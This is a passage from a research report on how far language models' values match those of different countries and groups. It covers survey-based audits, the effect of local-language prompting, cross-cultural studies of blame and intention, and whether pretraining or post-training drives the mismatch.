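The Western tilt persists in newer models. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini advised people in ten countries on ten personal dilemmas. On average, all three favoured the individual over the group more than survey respondents in those countries did. The gap was largest in Nigeria, at 1.85 points compared with an average of 0.76. It was wider in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles and reversed in those about authority at work. In Japan the models favoured the group more than survey respondents did, apparently because they relied on an old stereotype of a more traditional country.

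A developer's home country seems to have little effect on whose values its model reproduces. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 144 questions across 66 countries. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar, and was not especially close to China.

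The clearest change is in the effect of asking questions in a local language. In 2023, asking Anthropic's model questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring its answers closer to those of people who speak those languages. Liu and colleagues found that using the local language helped in over 82% of 240 comparisons, though the gains were often small. GPT-5's similarity to China rose from 0.835 to 0.860 when the questions were in Chinese, and to 0.895 when they were in English with an instruction to answer as a Chinese person. Asking in German barely changed its similarity to Germany. In the audit of personal advice, using a local language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and had no effect on GPT-5.4's.

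Part of the improvement could come from the method. The earlier studies measured the probability a model gave to each answer, whereas Liu and colleagues asked models to write out percentages for all the answers. A model can do this well by estimating the poll result, whatever its own answer would be. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that models can make such estimates well for countries around the world. A model may therefore estimate Egyptians' views roughly correctly and still give an Egyptian advice that suits an American.

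Models also still don't fully reproduce the variety within a population. According to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), when models answer as a "typical person", their answers place them among the Catholic countries of Europe and vary much less than real people's. The variety they miss includes unpleasant people. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) describes tests in which models played invented people and answered survey questions about motives. In October 2026 the researchers extended the tests to four recent Claude models, including Fable 5.1.

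### Groups that nobody has compared

These studies provide very little evidence about most of the people in this report. None of the four early studies compares urban with rural people, carers with non-carers, or people who can read with people who can't. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers occupation, at least in the sense that it prompts models to answer as someone with a given job. Breakdowns by urban or rural residence, caring role or literacy may exist, but they are not standard.

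Education and class are the nearest substitutes, though rough ones, and both point to a worse match for people with less of a voice online. Our carer may have a degree, and her father may have left school at 14 but written to the newspaper every week. The widowed Americans in OpinionQA probably include many who nursed a husband or wife, but the results don't separate them from those who didn't.

Researchers may not need new interviews to study rural people and people who can't read. The World Values Survey mostly sends interviewers to people's homes, so it can include people who can't read, and its public data show whether each person lives in a town or a rural area. Researchers could rerun the Egyptian comparison using villagers' existing answers.

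### The man who poisoned the well

Surveys of this kind ask what people approve of, but societies also differ in how they decide whether someone is to blame. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) told stories about wrongdoing to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small communities that live by hunting, herding, fishing or growing their own food. In one story, a man poisons a village's water supply, and some listeners heard that he meant to while others heard that it was an accident. Other stories were about theft, hitting someone and eating forbidden food.

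On average, the odds of a judgment one step harsher on a five-point scale were five times as high if the man acted deliberately or had a motive. The factor was about 20 for theft and only 1.5 for forbidden food. Intention made no significant overall difference on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, or among the Himba, who herd cattle in southern Africa. It made the most difference in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a European farming community, so the contrast isn't simply between city and countryside.

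Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue against the view that some peoples don't care about intentions. Every society in the study excused some acts, such as hitting a man in self-defence. The differences between societies also depended heavily on the type of wrong. In parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings failed crops and dead children whether or not the couple knew they were related, but the same people distinguish carefully between someone who breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident and someone who does it on purpose.

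Most of a language model's text comes from places where an honest mistake is a good excuse, so the model might treat that view as universal. Or it might apply an outsider's summary, such as "the Himba ignore intentions", to every case of accidental damage, much as Anthropic's model exaggerated Russian views on sex. To avoid both errors, it would need information about how people in a particular place judge a particular kind of wrong, and few of those people have written about that.

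Nobody seems to have tested language models on these stories. The closest test is probably *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), in which models received profiles of six small-scale societies, including the Hadza and the Tsimané from Barrett's study, and played economic games as their members would. Those games test how people share and trade, not how they assign blame. The stories would better test what text leaves out if the models were given only the society's name. General theories about small communities may not help much either. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that farmers in a small Nicaraguan community were very willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

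### Text, raters or instructions

A mismatch between a model's values and a population's could come from the pretraining corpus, the people who rate answers during post-training, or the instructions given to those raters and the model. Researchers usually try to separate these causes by comparing a model before and after post-training.

The OpinionQA scores for two OpenAI models show a typical pattern. The first, davinci, had only been through pretraining.

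| Similarity to Americans who | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| earn less than $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| earn $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| are very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| are very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

Post-training seems to have made the model less like everyone, and least like poorer and more conservative people. The groups it most resembled were similar to the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and had degrees. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later pretrained model.

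Raters can't fully explain whose values models reproduce, though. Almost none of OpenAI's raters were 65 or over, which could account for the poor match with older people, but models trained without human ratings matched older people poorly too. Durmus and colleagues also found that the amount of training on human ratings, which came mostly from North Americans, had little effect on which countries their model resembled.

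Better evidence for the role of pretraining comes from reward models, which learn from people's ratings to score answers and then guide post-training. A reward model is usually built from an ordinary language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. When the prompt was to name the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. One built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings.

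The pattern held for wider lists of words. Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher, Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher, and the pretrained models differed in the same way. The difference persisted when the researchers trained new reward models on identical data, so models trained on the same people's ratings can end up with different values. This places the cause in pretraining but doesn't prove that the text is responsible, since Llama and Gemma differ in other ways.

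Changing a model's training text gives more direct evidence. AceGPT is Llama 2 with further training on Arabic and English. In the study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, it scored 49% on Egyptians when the questions were in Arabic, compared with 45% for Llama 2. On Americans, with questions in English, it scored 55%, compared with 64% for Llama 2. The added text moved the model closer to Egyptians and further from Americans.

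Post-training can also hide a leaning without removing it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the pretrained and post-trained versions of a small Llama model and reports that post-training left the model's internal partisan structure intact. In other cases post-training changes more, but the direction varies by model. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that when a cultural norm conflicted with what a person wanted, post-training made Llama more likely to side with the person and made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to side with the norm.

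Raters who compare answers may influence a model's values less than the people who write example answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced models' stances on issues such as immigration through post-training and found that most of the change happened early, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Later training on people's preferences changed little, because the answers they compared usually expressed similar values. Small imbalances of opinion in a corpus can still grow. In controlled experiments, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that post-training amplified whichever opinion was more common, and that new models could pick up the resulting preference by learning from an older model's answers.

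Instructions are the hardest cause to isolate. Anthropic's 2023 model had written principles encouraging it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but it still answered most like Americans. Raters follow instructions too, though, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that project managers and clients often decide which values raters should apply. None of these experiments kept the instructions the same and changed only the raters.

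The evidence suggests that a good part of the mismatch comes from pretraining, and that post-training also affects it, in ways that vary by developer. It doesn't show how much of the mismatch arises because some people never wrote anything, and how much because filters removed what others wrote.

### Friendly and combative questions

All of these scores depend on the assumption that a model's survey answers reflect something stable. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested this by asking 12 models ten questions from international value surveys in 30 ways, using neutral, friendly and combative instructions. They placed the models on a well-known map of world cultures, with one axis running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values.

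The ten models that answered enough questions all fell in the self-expressive half, including three from China's Qwen family. Their exact positions were much less reliable. A change of tone moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common answer for only 4 of 29 wordings.

Nguyen and Ahmad compared this noise with the differences between models:

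noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated, σ_prompt is how much they vary with the wording, and σ_culture is how much the models differ from each other. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question combinations (42%). In those cases, a single answer can't reliably distinguish one model from the rest. This is a good reason to ignore rankings of models by culture, but a weaker objection to the general finding, because models can be hard to tell apart and still all give answers far from Ethiopia's.

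Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does in conversation, as Santurkar and colleagues concede. People seldom ask a chatbot to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10, but they do ask for advice on everyday decisions, such as whether to go to a cousin's wedding.

### When a good match would be a bad thing

A model that matched a population perfectly would reproduce its prejudices in the same proportions. Santurkar and colleagues give racist views as an example and recommend their questions to developers as a way to find problems, not as a target to optimize. No model could match everyone anyway, because people disagree, as Democrats and Republicans do about guns. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, by Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, therefore separately measures how closely models' answers match the values of WEIRD countries and whether those answers conflict with human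 rights principles.

The tests on malice show why a model's purpose matters. A model that can't simulate spiteful people is a poor substitute for a survey, but few people want a spiteful assistant. Similarly, a model that advises a carer in Nigeria doesn't have to share the average Nigerian's opinions, but it does need to identify which obligations to her family she is likely to take seriously, and it should check with her when these are unclear.

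A poor match is therefore mainly a warning that a model may misjudge what certain people want. Some mismatches are harmless, and a few may be improvements. Telling them apart requires debate about the values themselves, and the people affected have a good claim to take part.

### Asking the people who don't post

Better prompts are the easiest remedy. AlKhamissi and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to reason like an anthropologist about a person's background before answering. This raised its score for matching Egyptians from 48% to 51% and helped most with groups it had matched badly. But a prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned.

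Surveys add information, including figures that posts alone can't supply. Liu and colleagues gave models a country's real answers to five survey questions and asked them to predict its answers to the others. For China, with the questions in English, the models' average similarity to the real answers rose from 0.812 to 0.860, compared with 0.836 when the models were only told to answer as a Chinese person. GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the survey answers, perhaps because it already had enough information.

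However, the World Values Survey includes questions about democracy, religion and abortion, not about whether a daughter should give up her job to keep her father at home. It also covers only adults in private households, so it would exclude the father if he moved into a care home.

Interviews let people raise subjects that a questionnaire leaves out, and they don't require anyone to write. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford had 1,052 Americans talk to an AI interviewer about their lives for two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to answer a standard social survey as that person. It matched people's answers 85% as accurately as they matched their own answers two weeks later. Models given only a person's age, sex, race and politics did clearly worse. Interviews also narrowed the gaps in accuracy between racial and political groups. But everyone in the study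 lived in the United States, and it would be hard to include people who can't speak for two hours or don't have two hours free.

Some developers have asked the public what rules a model should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants' principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on the participants' principles did as well at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias on a standard test. But the two models had similar political leanings on the OpinionQA questions.

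In 2025 OpenAI asked over 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with its existing rules, and the company changed some of the rules they disagreed with. Both exercises took place online, so they left out people without internet access. They also left out people who can't follow a written question about a chatbot, such as small children and people with advanced dementia. A relative could answer for them, but might not give the answers they would.
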